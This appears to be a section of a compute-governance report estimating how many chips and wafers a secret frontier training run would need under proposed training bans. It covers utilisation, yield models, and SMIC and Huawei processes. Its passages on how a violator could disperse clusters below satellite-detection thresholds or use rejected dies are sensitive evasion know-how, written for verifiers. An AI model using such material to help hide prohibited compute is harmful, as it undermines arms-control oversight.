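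The 8-bit speeds for the H100, B200 and B300 follow from IFP's server specifications, and the 16-bit speeds for the B200 and B300 are half their 8-bit speeds. The GB200 and GB300, the versions Nvidia sells in racks of 72, have peak speeds about 10% higher, which is why some developers divide by 2,250 and others by 2,500. The TPU and 950-series rows use the specifications Google and Huawei announced in 2025.

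*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives a 16-bit peak of 376 trillion FLOP/s for the older 910B. The 910C joins two dies of that kind in one package, so its peak should be about 752 trillion FLOP/s. IFP's estimate that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C gives almost the same number, since the H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100.

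Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Its row starts from *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which puts its 8-bit speed at 3.5 times that of the GB300. The fast links between neighbouring chips improve by a factor of only 1.67. At 40% utilisation, the reference run would need about 64,300 GB300s. About 18,400 Rubins could replace them if training speed rose as much as arithmetic speed, or about 38,500 if it rose only as much as link speed. The true figure will probably fall between the two, at a point that depends on the model.

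The number of wafers depends on the number of logic dies, because fabs make dies rather than packages. A B200 replaces 2.3 H100s, but it contains two large dies while an H100 contains one, so most of its advantage disappears when we count wafers instead of accelerators.

### When memory or networking sets the pace

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, but a chip can do arithmetic only as fast as it receives data. The mixture-of-experts design makes it harder to keep chips supplied. All the experts must be in memory even though each token uses only a few, so developers spread them over many chips and send every token to the chips that hold its experts. Nvidia's engineers found that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. The small experts also split the work into many small multiplications, which leave parts of each chip idle.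 Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1-405B, which has no experts, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3.

H100-equivalents understate how fast newer chips train mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. A GB200 is worth 2.5 H100s by its specifications, but in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks it was as fast as 2.8, and a GB300 was as fast as 3.4. The engineers had divided the model's experts among groups of 64 chips. A group of GB200s fits in one rack, where fast links connect all the chips, but a group of H100s spans eight servers, and the links between servers carry about a tenth as much data as those inside. The GB200's larger memory also helped because the engineers had to discard and recompute fewer results.

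For Huawei's chips, by contrast, the table's count is too low. The 910C has 76% of the H100's peak speed, but *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it only 60% as good in practice. On that basis, the reference run would need about 271,000 chips, not the 214,000 in the table. The 30% utilisation that Huawei's engineers reported gives a similar count of about 285,000. The paper also says that Huawei's chips are less reliable than Nvidia's, which would mean more restarts and more spares, and that the 950 series has a lower overall performance rating than its predecessor, the 910C. The rating multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, and the 950 chips gain speed by using fewer bits.

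Reinforcement learning is limited by memory more often than pretraining is, because the model has to generate text one token at a time before it can learn from the result. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is more than twice the chip-time of Beam's pretraining. At least 79% of those chips generated the model's attempts, and the rest did the training. If a future run of 5e26 FLOP consisted largely of reinforcement learning, 162,500 H100s would not finish it in 90 days.

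An inspector can't easily tell from outside how much useful work a chip is doing. When memory is the bottleneck, the standard measure of how busy a GPU is can stay high while the GPU does less useful arithmetic, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). The number of chips and their start date give an upper limit on the training compute. For a closer estimate, the inspector needs to know what model the chips are training.

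Memory could also set a minimum cluster size, but it hardly matters at the proposed limits. Kundu and colleagues estimate that training needs 8 to 16 GB of memory per billion parameters. The 80 H100s that could perform 1e24 FLOP in a year have 6.4 terabytes in total, enough for a model with 400 to 800 billion parameters by that estimate.

### Whether the chips must sit in one place

The reference cluster would be easy to spot at a single site, so a violator would want to split it across several. Kundu and colleagues list a power draw of 10.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so 162,500 chips would draw about 210 megawatts before cooling. That is about twenty times the power draw at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a data center.

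Developers have already trained models across several sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on multiple clusters. According to Epoch, once training runs can't get any longer, the two ways to keep increasing compute are to train across multiple clusters and to build bigger clusters faster.

How much a developer loses by doing this depends on how it divides the work. Splitting individual layers of the model between chips requires heavy traffic at every layer, and Nvidia's engineers advise keeping that traffic within a server or a rack. Data parallelism requires the least traffic. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, trains it on different text, and then combines its corrections with those of the other groups. A developer with several sites would naturally give each site its own copies and send only the corrections over the long-distance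 links.

McGuire thinks training is still easiest with all the chips in a single location. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, even inside one cluster of 512 GPUs, placing a job on randomly chosen machines can make it two to three times slower. The two known examples of runs split across clusters come from companies with some of the largest data centres and best networks in the world. They show that a few big clusters can share a run, but not that dozens of small ones can.

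At 10,000 H100s per site, roughly the satellite threshold, the reference run would need 17 sites. With Scher and Thiergart's groups of 5,000, it would need 33. If each site lost half its speed while waiting for the others, the violator would need twice as many chips and sites. Dispersal makes the cluster harder to see but increases the number of chips that someone has to manufacture in secret, and a verifier watching the fabs might notice that manufacturing.

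If training were banned at 1e24 FLOP, a violator would have no reason to spread the chips across several sites. The 325 H100s needed to reach that total in 90 days fit in about ten racks and draw a little over 400 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

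## Convert accelerators into logic wafers at a given yield

The reference run needs 162,500 H100s, and each of them contains one logic die. The H200 contains the same die, according to IFP, so the wafer count is the same for both chips. To get from accelerators to wafers, Epoch AI uses this formula in the methodology for its dataset of AI chip components:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

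Dies per wafer is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, whether they work or not. Die yield is the share of those dies that the maker can use. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after the maker joins the logic die to its memory. When a package fails, the die inside it is lost too.

For accelerators with more than one logic die, the number to divide is the number of accelerators times the number of logic dies in each.

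Lecture notes from the University of North Dakota, *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)*, illustrate the two yields with a batch of 20 dies. Seventeen pass the first test, so the die yield is 85%. One of the 17 fails after packaging, so the packaging yield is 94%. The overall yield is 16 chips from 20 dies, or 80%.

The reference case assumes 62 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%. Multiplying these gives 42.1 working H100s per wafer, so 162,500 of them take 3,860 wafers, or about 3,900.

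That figure counts only finished wafers. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for chips, also multiplies by a wafer yield, because fabs scrap some wafers before testing the dies. WikiChip's *Yield* likewise counts only dies on finished wafers. A fab that scrapped 3% of its wafers would have to start about 4,000 to finish 3,900.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², and Nvidia (2022) gives the area of the H100's die as 814 mm². Dividing one by the other gives 86.8. But the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular, so many of those around the rim would be incomplete. The usual formula subtracts them:

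dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. In the second term, πd is the wafer's circumference and √(2S) is the diagonal of a square die, so the formula subtracts one die for each diagonal that fits along the circumference. For the H100, it subtracts 23.4 dies and leaves 63 whole ones. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which reduces the effective diameter to 294 mm and the count to 60.

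Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) counts 72 H100-size dies on the same wafer. The article compares the H100 with Cerebras' own AI chip, which takes up most of a wafer. It doesn't explain the count, but some geometry suggests where the difference comes from.

One reason is that the formula is only an approximation. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several such formulas with exact counts and calculated coefficients to make them more accurate. The exact count depends on the die's area and shape, and on how the fab positions the dies on the wafer. Ng, Tam and colleagues (2020) review this positioning problem in *A Review of Wafer Packing and New Results*.

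If the H100's die were a square with 28.5 mm sides, a regular grid with four dies meeting at the wafer's centre would fit 68 dies inside Epoch AI's margin, eight more than the formula gives. The fab could reach 72 by using the wafer up to its rim and shifting each row sideways to fit as many dies as possible.

A real fab would probably get fewer than 72 dies per wafer, because it needs a margin at the rim, narrow gaps between dies for cutting, and space for test structures. The calculator from TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis company, has inputs for all three. Staggered rows are also awkward to cut, since a saw works best in straight lines across the whole wafer. AnySilicon, a website with its own calculator, recommends getting the final figure from the foundry.

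Using 72 dies per wafer instead of 62 would reduce the wafers needed for the reference cluster by only 14%, to about 3,300. The reference case uses 62, which is within the formula's range.

### Why large dies fail more often

Fabs measure how clean a process is by its defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Cutress (2020) reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² in August 2020, and that the company expected to get below 0.10 within months. The H100 uses a version of this process customised for Nvidia. The calculations here use 0.1 defects per cm², as Cerebras does in its comparison, although the true figure may have fallen since 2020.

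At that density, a wafer has about 70 defects. If the fab is making 1 cm² dies, roughly the size of a phone processor, about 640 fit on the wafer, and the defects can ruin only a tenth of them. A wafer fits only 62 H100 dies. They cover less of its area and have about 50 defects among them, enough to hit most of the dies. Because some dies have two or more defects by chance, about 27 have none.

This makes large dies expensive. Feng and Ma calculate that defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² single-die chip at 5 nm.

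Yield depends on the average number of defects per die, m, which is the defect density times the die's area. For the H100, m is 0.1 × 8.14, or 0.814. The three most common yield models differ in the assumed distribution of defects across the wafer.

The Poisson model treats every defect as landing at random, independently of the others. The share of dies with no defects is then

yield = e^(−m)

which is 44% for the H100. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* warns that this model is badly pessimistic for large chips. Real defects tend to cluster, for example where something has scratched the wafer. A cluster may hit one die five times, but it can ruin that die only once, so more of the other dies escape.

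Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place, with values near the average more common than extreme ones. The formula is

yield = ((1 − e^(−m)) ÷ m)²

which gives 47%.

The negative binomial model has an adjustable amount of clustering:

yield = (1 + m ÷ c)^(−c)

The clustering parameter c is small when defects are heavily clustered. With c = 3, the H100's yield is 49%, and with c = 1 it would be 55%. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling*, clustering effectively disappears once c exceeds 4 or 5, and the yield then approaches the Poisson model's.

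The choice of yield model hardly matters for a mature TSMC process, because all three models imply that about half of H100 dies have at least one defect. It matters much more for a process with more defects, as this table of defect-free H100 dies shows.

| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 27% |
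| 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 8% |

Cutress considers a defect density below 0.5 per cm² usually good. That may be true for small chips, but a fab at 0.5 would get only a handful of perfect H100 dies from each wafer. The estimate of how many wafers such a fab would need is also more than four times as high under the Poisson model as under the negative binomial model. An analyst estimating what a new, inexperienced fab could produce should therefore avoid the Poisson model, because its lower output estimate could make a dangerous fab look harmless.

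### Selling dies with faulty parts switched off

If Nvidia could sell only perfect dies, the reference cluster would take 5,500 to 6,100 wafers. But it can also sell some defective dies, because it designs the die with more parts than the product needs. The H100's die has 144 cores, the repeated units that do the arithmetic, and the main version of the H100 uses 132. Nvidia also enables only 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of cache (a small on-chip memory) and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. If a core is defective, Nvidia can switch it off and sell the die as a normal H100.

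The number of spare cores does little to limit yield. The main version uses 66 of the die's 72 pairs of cores, so a die can lose six pairs. If defects landed independently at 0.1 per cm², fewer than one die in 10,000 would have more than six defects.

What matters more is where a defect lands. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and internal connections take up as much as half of such a chip. Designers can make these parts tolerate faults too, but Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the H100 it protects. A simple calculation shows what difference this makes. If a defect is fatal only when it lands in an unprotected area, the yield formulas still work, with the unprotected area in place of the whole die:

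- If half the die is unprotected, the usable yield is 67% or 68%, depending on the model.
- If a quarter is unprotected, it is about 82%.

A 70% yield would mean slightly less than half of the die is unprotected, and an 85% yield would mean about a fifth is. Both are plausible at TSMC's defect density. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it ignores dies that fail for other reasons, such as running too slowly. Cerebras also points out that a cluster of defects can overwhelm the spare parts, and that even fault-tolerant chips do not yield close to 100%.

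Nvidia can also sell some dies that are too damaged for the main version of the H100 as a lower-grade product. The version for standard PCIe expansion slots has only 114 active cores and, by Nvidia's preliminary figures, 80% of the main version's 16-bit speed.

A state building its own secret cluster could take this further, since it wouldn't have to sell its chips. It could use dies with 100 working cores, if its engineers were willing to run a cluster of unequal chips. It could also use more than 132 cores on its best dies. A die with all 144 would be up to 9% faster at the same clock speed, although it would draw more power. A commercial maker's yield may therefore understate the computing power a violator could get from each wafer, and inspectors would have to track rejected dies as well as good ones.

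### The reference case at different yields

Epoch AI notes that neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose die yields, so it draws them from ranges. Its general range for advanced processes is 50% to 85%, with larger dies towards the lower end. For the dies in Nvidia's B200, which measure about 800 mm² and are made on the same family of processes as the H100's, Epoch AI uses 40% to 70% and considers 60% the most likely.

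By that standard, the reference case's 70% is optimistic. At 60%, the cluster would need about 4,500 wafers. But for a verifier, an optimistic figure is the safer error, as it was with utilisation. The 97% packaging yield is better supported, since it is the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate of 95% to 99% for the version of CoWoS in the H100.

The next table gives the number of wafers at five die yields for the reference run and the three proposed bans. All rows use 62 dies per wafer, 97% packaging yield, and 90-day runs at 40% utilisation.

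| Die yield | Working H100s per wafer | Wafers for 1e24 FLOP | Wafers for 1e25 FLOP | Wafers for 5e26 FLOP (reference) | Wafers for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 51 | 7 | 64 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 70% | 42 | 8 | 77 | 3,900 | 7,700 |
| 50% | 30 | 11 | 108 | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| 30% | 18 | 18 | 180 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 6 | 54 | 540 | 27,000 | 54,000 |

The bottom two rows represent a fab in serious difficulty, perhaps because it is new to the process or lacks the best equipment. Without recovery of faulty dies, the negative binomial model gives a 30% yield at about 0.18 defects per cm² and a 10% yield at about 0.43. With recovery, a fab could reach the same yields with considerably more defects.

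Even a fab with a low yield could make enough chips to break the strictest ban in the table, which is set at 1e24 FLOP. Fabs move wafers in boxes of 25, and one box would supply the 325 H100s needed for a 90-day run of that size at any die yield above about 22%. To break a ban at 1e27 FLOP with a 90-day run, a fab with a 10% yield would have to process 54,000 wafers, which would be much harder to hide.

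Die yield affects the result far more than the other two terms in the formula. This table changes one input at a time, including utilisation, and keeps the others at their reference values.

| Input | Range | Wafers for the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 99% to 95% | 3,800 to 3,900 |
| Dies per wafer | 72 to 60 | 3,300 to 4,000 |
| Die yield, Epoch AI's general range | 85% to 50% | 3,200 to 5,400 |
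| Utilisation | 40% to 13% | 3,900 to 11,900 |
| Die yield, including poor fabs | 85% to 10% | 3,200 to 27,000 |

The lower utilisation comes from Reflection's training run for its Beam model. A developer who did as badly on H100s would need three times as many wafers, the same increase as if die yield fell from 70% to 23%. Because the two effects multiply, a state with both a poor fab and inexperienced engineers might need 83,000 wafers, at a die yield of 10% and utilisation of 13%.

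Because yield is in the denominator, a change in yield matters most when yield is low. A fall from 85% to 80% adds about 200 wafers to the reference case, while a fall from 15% to 10% adds 9,000. An error of a few percentage points is tolerable for an established fab like TSMC's, but it can change the wafer estimate by half for a struggling fab. Information about a struggling fab's yield would therefore be especially valuable to an intelligence agency.

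### Accelerators with two logic dies

The 71,400 B200s that could do the reference run contain 142,800 logic dies, each almost as large as the H100's. With the same number of dies per wafer and the same yield as the H100, they would take about 3,400 wafers, only 12% fewer than the H100s would.

Packaging losses may cancel even that small saving. The B200 uses a newer version of CoWoS, and Epoch AI gives its packaging yield as 65% to 95%. Every failed package wastes two logic dies. At an 80% packaging yield and a 60% die yield, the reference run would take 4,800 wafers of B200 dies, compared with 4,500 of H100 dies at the same die yield. Epoch AI notes that a design change fixed the early packaging problems by late 2024, so the current packaging yield is probably near the top of the range.

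Both dies in a B200 have to work, but the maker tests them before packaging and joins only good ones, so the wafer count depends on the die yield, not its square. The risk in attaching the dies does compound, and Feng and Ma's packaging formula multiplies by the chance of success once for each die.

Testing dies before packaging also means that several small dies can produce a higher yield than one large die, as IAPS mentions, because a defect ruins a smaller piece of silicon. The B200 doesn't benefit much because its dies are so large, but a secret producer could design an accelerator with small dies from the start.

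If the H100's die were split into two halves, with 10% of each half used for the connection between them, as Feng and Ma assume in their examples, the negative binomial model gives a defect-free yield of 66% for the halves at 0.1 defects per cm², compared with 49% for the whole die. At 0.5 defects per cm², the yields are 19% and 8%. Fabs with more defects therefore gain proportionally more from small dies, and the wafer counts for poor fabs in the table above are high partly because they assume a die as large as the H100's.

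To split the die, the producer would need a new design and more packaging, and the connection between the halves would be slower than wiring within one die. Splitting also gains less because many defective large dies are already usable once their faulty cores are switched off. Feng and Ma find that further splitting soon stops being worthwhile. In their 5 nm example, going from three dies to five saves less than 10% of the cost of defects, while the overheads grow.

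### Common errors

Most mistakes in this conversion make the wafer count too low, so a small hidden fab looks more capable than it is.

- **Counting gross dies as good ones.** Gross dies are all the whole dies on a wafer, and TechInsights' calculator reports them separately from net dies, the ones that work. Dividing 162,500 by 62 gives about 2,600 wafers. That is a third too low at a 70% yield, and only about a tenth of the true number at a 10% yield.
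- **Ignoring the wafer's edge.** The University of North Dakota's notes divide the wafer's area by the die's area, and warn that this is an approximation. It works reasonably well for small dies. For the H100 it gives 86 dies per wafer, and so about 2,800 wafers for the reference run.
- **Treating a two-die package as one die.** This halves the number of wafers. For B200s at the reference yields, it would give 1,700 instead of 3,400.
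- **Applying a small chip's yield to a large one.** Before its 5 nm process entered mass production, TSMC announced an average yield of about 80% for a test chip. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* works out that the chip measured only about 18 mm². An 80% yield at that size implies about 1.25 defects per cm², and at that density no more than about 1% of H100-size dies would be free of defects.
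- **Mixing up units or formulas.** Cerebras gives the defect density as 0.001 per mm², which equals 0.1 per cm², and confusing the two puts the number of defects off by a factor of 100. The University of North Dakota's yield formula looks like the negative binomial but does not divide m by the exponent. With an exponent of 3, it gives the H100 a yield of 17% instead of 49%. The exponent there reflects the number of critical manufacturing steps, so the formula makes sense only with a defect density for each step, not one for the whole process.

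## Repeat the calculation for other process nodes

The reference case assumes chips from TSMC's 5 nm process, which a secret producer is unlikely to have. To compare processes, an analyst can calculate how much computing capacity one wafer supplies:

H100-equivalents per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × H100-equivalents per accelerator ÷ logic dies per accelerator

For the H100, this is 62 × 70% × 97%, or about 42. Dividing 162,500 by 42 gives the 3,900 wafers of the reference case, and the same division works for any other accelerator.

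| Accelerator | Process | Die yield | H100-equivalents per accelerator | H100-equivalents per wafer | Accelerators for the reference run | Wafers for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm | 70% | 4.2 to 8.8 | 89 to 186 | 18,400 to 38,500 | 870 to 1,830 |
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 4 nm | 70% | 2.3 | 48 | 71,400 | 3,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5 nm, customised | 70% | 1 | 42 | 162,500 | 3,900 |
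| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 46% | 0.4 | 12 | 408,000 | 13,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 (7 nm) | 30% | 0.6 | 6.8 | 271,000 | 23,800 |
| Nvidia V100 | TSMC 12 nm | 70% | 0.13 | 5.3 | 1,290,000 | 30,500 |

SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker, and N+2 and N+3 are its two most recent processes. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, stands in for the 14 nm generation. The packaging yield is 97% for Nvidia's chips and 95% for Huawei's. The Huawei rows also allow for the gap between the chips' specified and actual performance.

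### What changes the amount of computing per wafer

A denser process fits more transistors, and so more arithmetic units, on the same area of silicon. Epoch AI gives a density of 224 million transistors per mm² for N3P, the TSMC process used to make Rubin, and 113 million for SMIC's N+3. If nothing else differed, an N3P wafer would provide about twice as much computing power as an N+3 wafer.

Power efficiency determines how much of that density a chip can use. Every operation releases heat, and cooling can remove only so much of it, so a designer with an inefficient process has to lower the clock speed or leave out some arithmetic units. SMIC is behind on efficiency too. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a phone processor from the N+3 line. SMIC had increased the density again, but the chip was still much less efficient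 than its foreign competitors' chips.

Die size and yield affect the wafer count as they did for the H100. Otherwise, the count depends on the chip's design, especially how much of the die does the arithmetic that training needs.

### Blackwell and Rubin

A wafer yields about 21 working B200s, which together have only 14% more computing capacity than the H100s from one wafer. The B200's process, which Nvidia calls 4 nm, is a version of the one used for the H100.

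That figure assumes that 97% of packages work, which now looks reasonable. According to TrendForce's *Advanced packaging market trends*, TSMC said in 2026 that more than 98% of its large CoWoS packages for several customers' AI chips worked. TSMC has an interest in reporting a high yield, but an error of a few percentage points would hardly change the wafer count.

Rubin's advantage is much larger. If each of its two main dies has the same size and yield as the H100's die, a wafer also supplies about 21 Rubins. At the low end of the table's range, training speeds up only as much as Rubin's links between chips, and at the high end it speeds up as much as Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic.

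Transistor density can't explain the whole improvement, because N3P is less than twice as dense as the 5 nm family, while Rubin's 8-bit peak is almost four times the B200's. Epoch AI attributes part of the improvement to Nvidia moving the input and output circuits onto separate small dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. The small dies need wafers too, and the table leaves them out. Nvidia may also have used many of the extra transistors for low-precision arithmetic, in which case a developer who trains in 16-bit would be closer to the lower value.

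Yields are often lower on a newer process. At a 50% die yield, the reference run would need 1,200 to 2,600 wafers of Rubin dies, still well below the 3,900 needed for the H100. Epoch AI uses median prices of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one, so the newer wafers don't cost much more. An inspector at TSMC should therefore treat a missing wafer of Rubin dies as seriously as two to four missing wafers of H100 dies.

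### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines

Export controls prevent SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Its 7 nm process, N+2, still reached volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC's equivalent (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*).

SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. The best DUV machines can't print parallel lines closer together than about 72 nm from centre to centre in one exposure, according to the standard formula for optical resolution. To make a finer pattern, a fab splits it across several masks. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between.

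Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, examined the SMIC-made Kirin 9030 phone processor under a microscope and found metal lines only 32.5 nm apart. The lines are 36 nm apart in the comparison chip, which uses Intel's most advanced process, 18A. Two interleaved DUV exposures would reach about 36 nm at best, so SMIC must be using more than two, and Cnews.cz thinks it probably uses at least four. The processor's transistor density is less impressive, only slightly higher than that of TSMC's 6 nm process.

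Repeated patterning slows production because every exposure takes time on a lithography machine. If one layer needs four exposures, the machine spends at least four times as long on it, and a fab with a fixed number of machines can process fewer wafers. The fab also has to coat, develop, etch and clean the wafer between exposures.

Each extra pass is another chance for a speck of dust to ruin a die. The patterns also have to line up to within a few nanometres, because a small shift can make neighbouring wires touch or leave them unevenly spaced. Some of the resulting dies work but run too slowly or use too much power. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports rumours that SMIC loses many large dies in this way.

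TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) attributes the 910C's low yield to DUV. That can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC made Nvidia's A100, whose die is slightly larger than the H100's, on its first 7 nm process, which didn't use EUV either. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the immaturity of SMIC's process, export controls and the size of the Ascend's dies. SMIC's yield could therefore rise a long way without EUV machines if its process matures and designers choose smaller dies.

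According to the same article, ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV machine that Chinese companies can still buy, can make 7 nm-class chips. It could probably make more advanced chips if a government were willing to pay for the slow production and low yield. A treaty that tracked only EUV machines would miss fabs that rely on DUV machines like this one.

### Conflicting estimates of SMIC's yield

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached almost 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to TrendForce. Tsai and Li add in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this figure is for the 910C, made on SMIC's N+2 process, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

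Three months later, the bank Mizuho Securities put the yield at about 30%. SMIC's yield may not have fallen, since both figures were outsiders' estimates and neither came with a definition of a good die. The Mizuho figure seems weaker. It is a single yield for the whole Ascend 910 series, given in a brief aside in a note about Nvidia. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes the sentence, which also includes the 910A among the chips Huawei would ship in 2025, although production of that chip stopped in 2020, according to McGuire.

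Phone chips offer a rough check, because SMIC makes them on similar processes. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of the dies for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, are good. At the same defect density, the yield for an 800 mm² die would be 12% under the Poisson model and 19% under the negative binomial model with moderate clustering.

For the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 mm², the two models give defect-free shares of 18% and 24%. If Huawei could tolerate defects in half of the die's area, the usable share would be 42% to 45%. The reported 30% and 40% fall between these two ranges, so both are plausible if Huawei can use some of its defective dies. But the 70% is only Epoch AI's assumption, so this check can't show which estimate is closer.

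Huawei does seem to rescue dies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the second generation of the Ascend 910 had fewer active cores than the original. It suggested that Huawei was either switching off cores because of low yield or using a smaller die to get more chips from SMIC's limited capacity. The second explanation doesn't fit the measurements, because the newer main die is almost 50% larger than the original, which TSMC made and which measured 456 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

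All these yield estimates are from 2025 or earlier, and SMIC has had more than a year to improve since then. The calculation below starts from 30%, but a verifier looking for the smallest dangerous number of wafers should use a higher yield.

### The Ascend 910C in full

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The formula for dies per wafer gives 80 at that size. If 30% are usable, a wafer supplies 24 good dies, enough for 12 accelerators. With a packaging yield of 95%, 11.4 of those work. Each is worth about 0.6 H100s in practice, so the wafer supplies 6.8 H100-equivalents.

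The reference run would then need about 24,000 wafers, six times as many as with H100s. Yield accounts for a factor of 2.3, because SMIC loses 70% of its dies instead of 30%. Almost all the rest comes from lower computing power per wafer. Even if every die worked, a wafer of Ascends would match only 24 H100s, while a wafer of H100s would hold 62.

The next table varies the die yield and keeps the other inputs the same.

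| Die yield | Where the figure comes from | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Financial Times, for early 2024 | 4.6 | 35,600 |
| 30% | Mizuho, May 2025 | 6.8 | 23,800 |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 9.1 | 17,800 |
| 50% | Illustration | 11.4 | 14,300 |
| 60% | Huawei's target | 13.7 | 11,900 |

Even if Huawei reached its target, it would need three times as many wafers as the reference case.

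The 0.6 figure, which McGuire attributes to DeepSeek's researchers, is uncertain. He doesn't name the workload, and he compares the 910C with the H100 in one place and the H200 in another. The H200 has faster memory, which matters most when a model is generating text, and a test of text generation would be a poor guide to training performance.

Huawei's engineers reported 30% utilisation when training Pangu Ultra MoE. At that utilisation, a 910C is worth 0.57 H100s running at the reference case's 40%, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. Other developers may do worse. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia's chips after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

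If better software closed the gap, the 910C would be worth 0.76 H100s, its ratio on paper, and the wafer count would fall to about 18,700. Using TechNode's peak of 800 trillion FLOP/s for the chip, instead of the 752 trillion behind that ratio, would lower the count to 17,600. The 0.6 figure already includes the Ascend's lower efficiency, so also reducing utilisation to 30% would count it twice.

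Packaging losses, on the other hand, could raise the count. Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of Ascend packages work, which would raise it from 24,000 to 28,200. But the packages may be easier to make than Nvidia's. An analyst cited by Wccftech, whose account TrendForce repeats, says that each of the 910C's dies has its own silicon base and that an ordinary organic substrate connects the two.

These numbers are small for a large chipmaker. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could start 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, although Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory to use that many. A 90-day training run that reaches 1e24 FLOP, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban, would require 48 wafers of 910C dies, which fit in two of a fab's standard boxes.

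It's unclear how closely these figures describe SMIC-made chips, because TSMC supplied many of the dies in the 910Cs sold so far. If SMIC's version has fewer working cores or runs more slowly, the 0.6 figure is too high for it.

### The Ascend 950 and the N+3 process

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on N+3. Its performance rating is lower than the 910C's, which McGuire takes as a sign that Chinese fabs may be struggling to make high-performance AI chips in quantity. But a wafer of 950 dies probably provides more computing power than a wafer of 910C dies.

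The reason is that Huawei reduced the dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably to improve the yield, according to Epoch AI. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. If 30% of the larger dies are good, the negative binomial model gives a yield of 46% for the smaller ones at the same defect density. The wafer then supplies 31 working accelerators instead of 11.

Each 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, about half the H100's 8-bit peak. If it falls as far short of its specifications as the 910C does, it is equivalent to about 0.4 H100s. Each wafer then yields 12 H100-equivalents, so the reference run takes 13,100 wafers.

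The main uncertainty is the yield of N+3, which seems to have no published estimate. The process needs more exposures than N+2 for its finest layers, so it could have more defects. At a 30% yield on the smaller dies, the reference run would take about 20,000 wafers, still fewer than with the 910C at the same yield.

Transistor density contributes little to the improvement. The 950's specified computing performance per mm² of silicon is only about 10% higher than the 910C's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used some of the die to make the chip easier to program, which doesn't increase its peak speed.

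The two versions of the 950 use the same die but different memory. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Huawei designed it for the stage in which a finished model reads a user's prompt, and it is probably worth less than 0.4 H100s for training. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second and should be better suited to training.

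Huawei plans to double the performance of each chip with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. The 960 will also use N+3, and Epoch AI expects the 970 to use a process only 20% denser. Most of the planned gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A secret cluster would then need fewer accelerators but nearly as many wafers as before.

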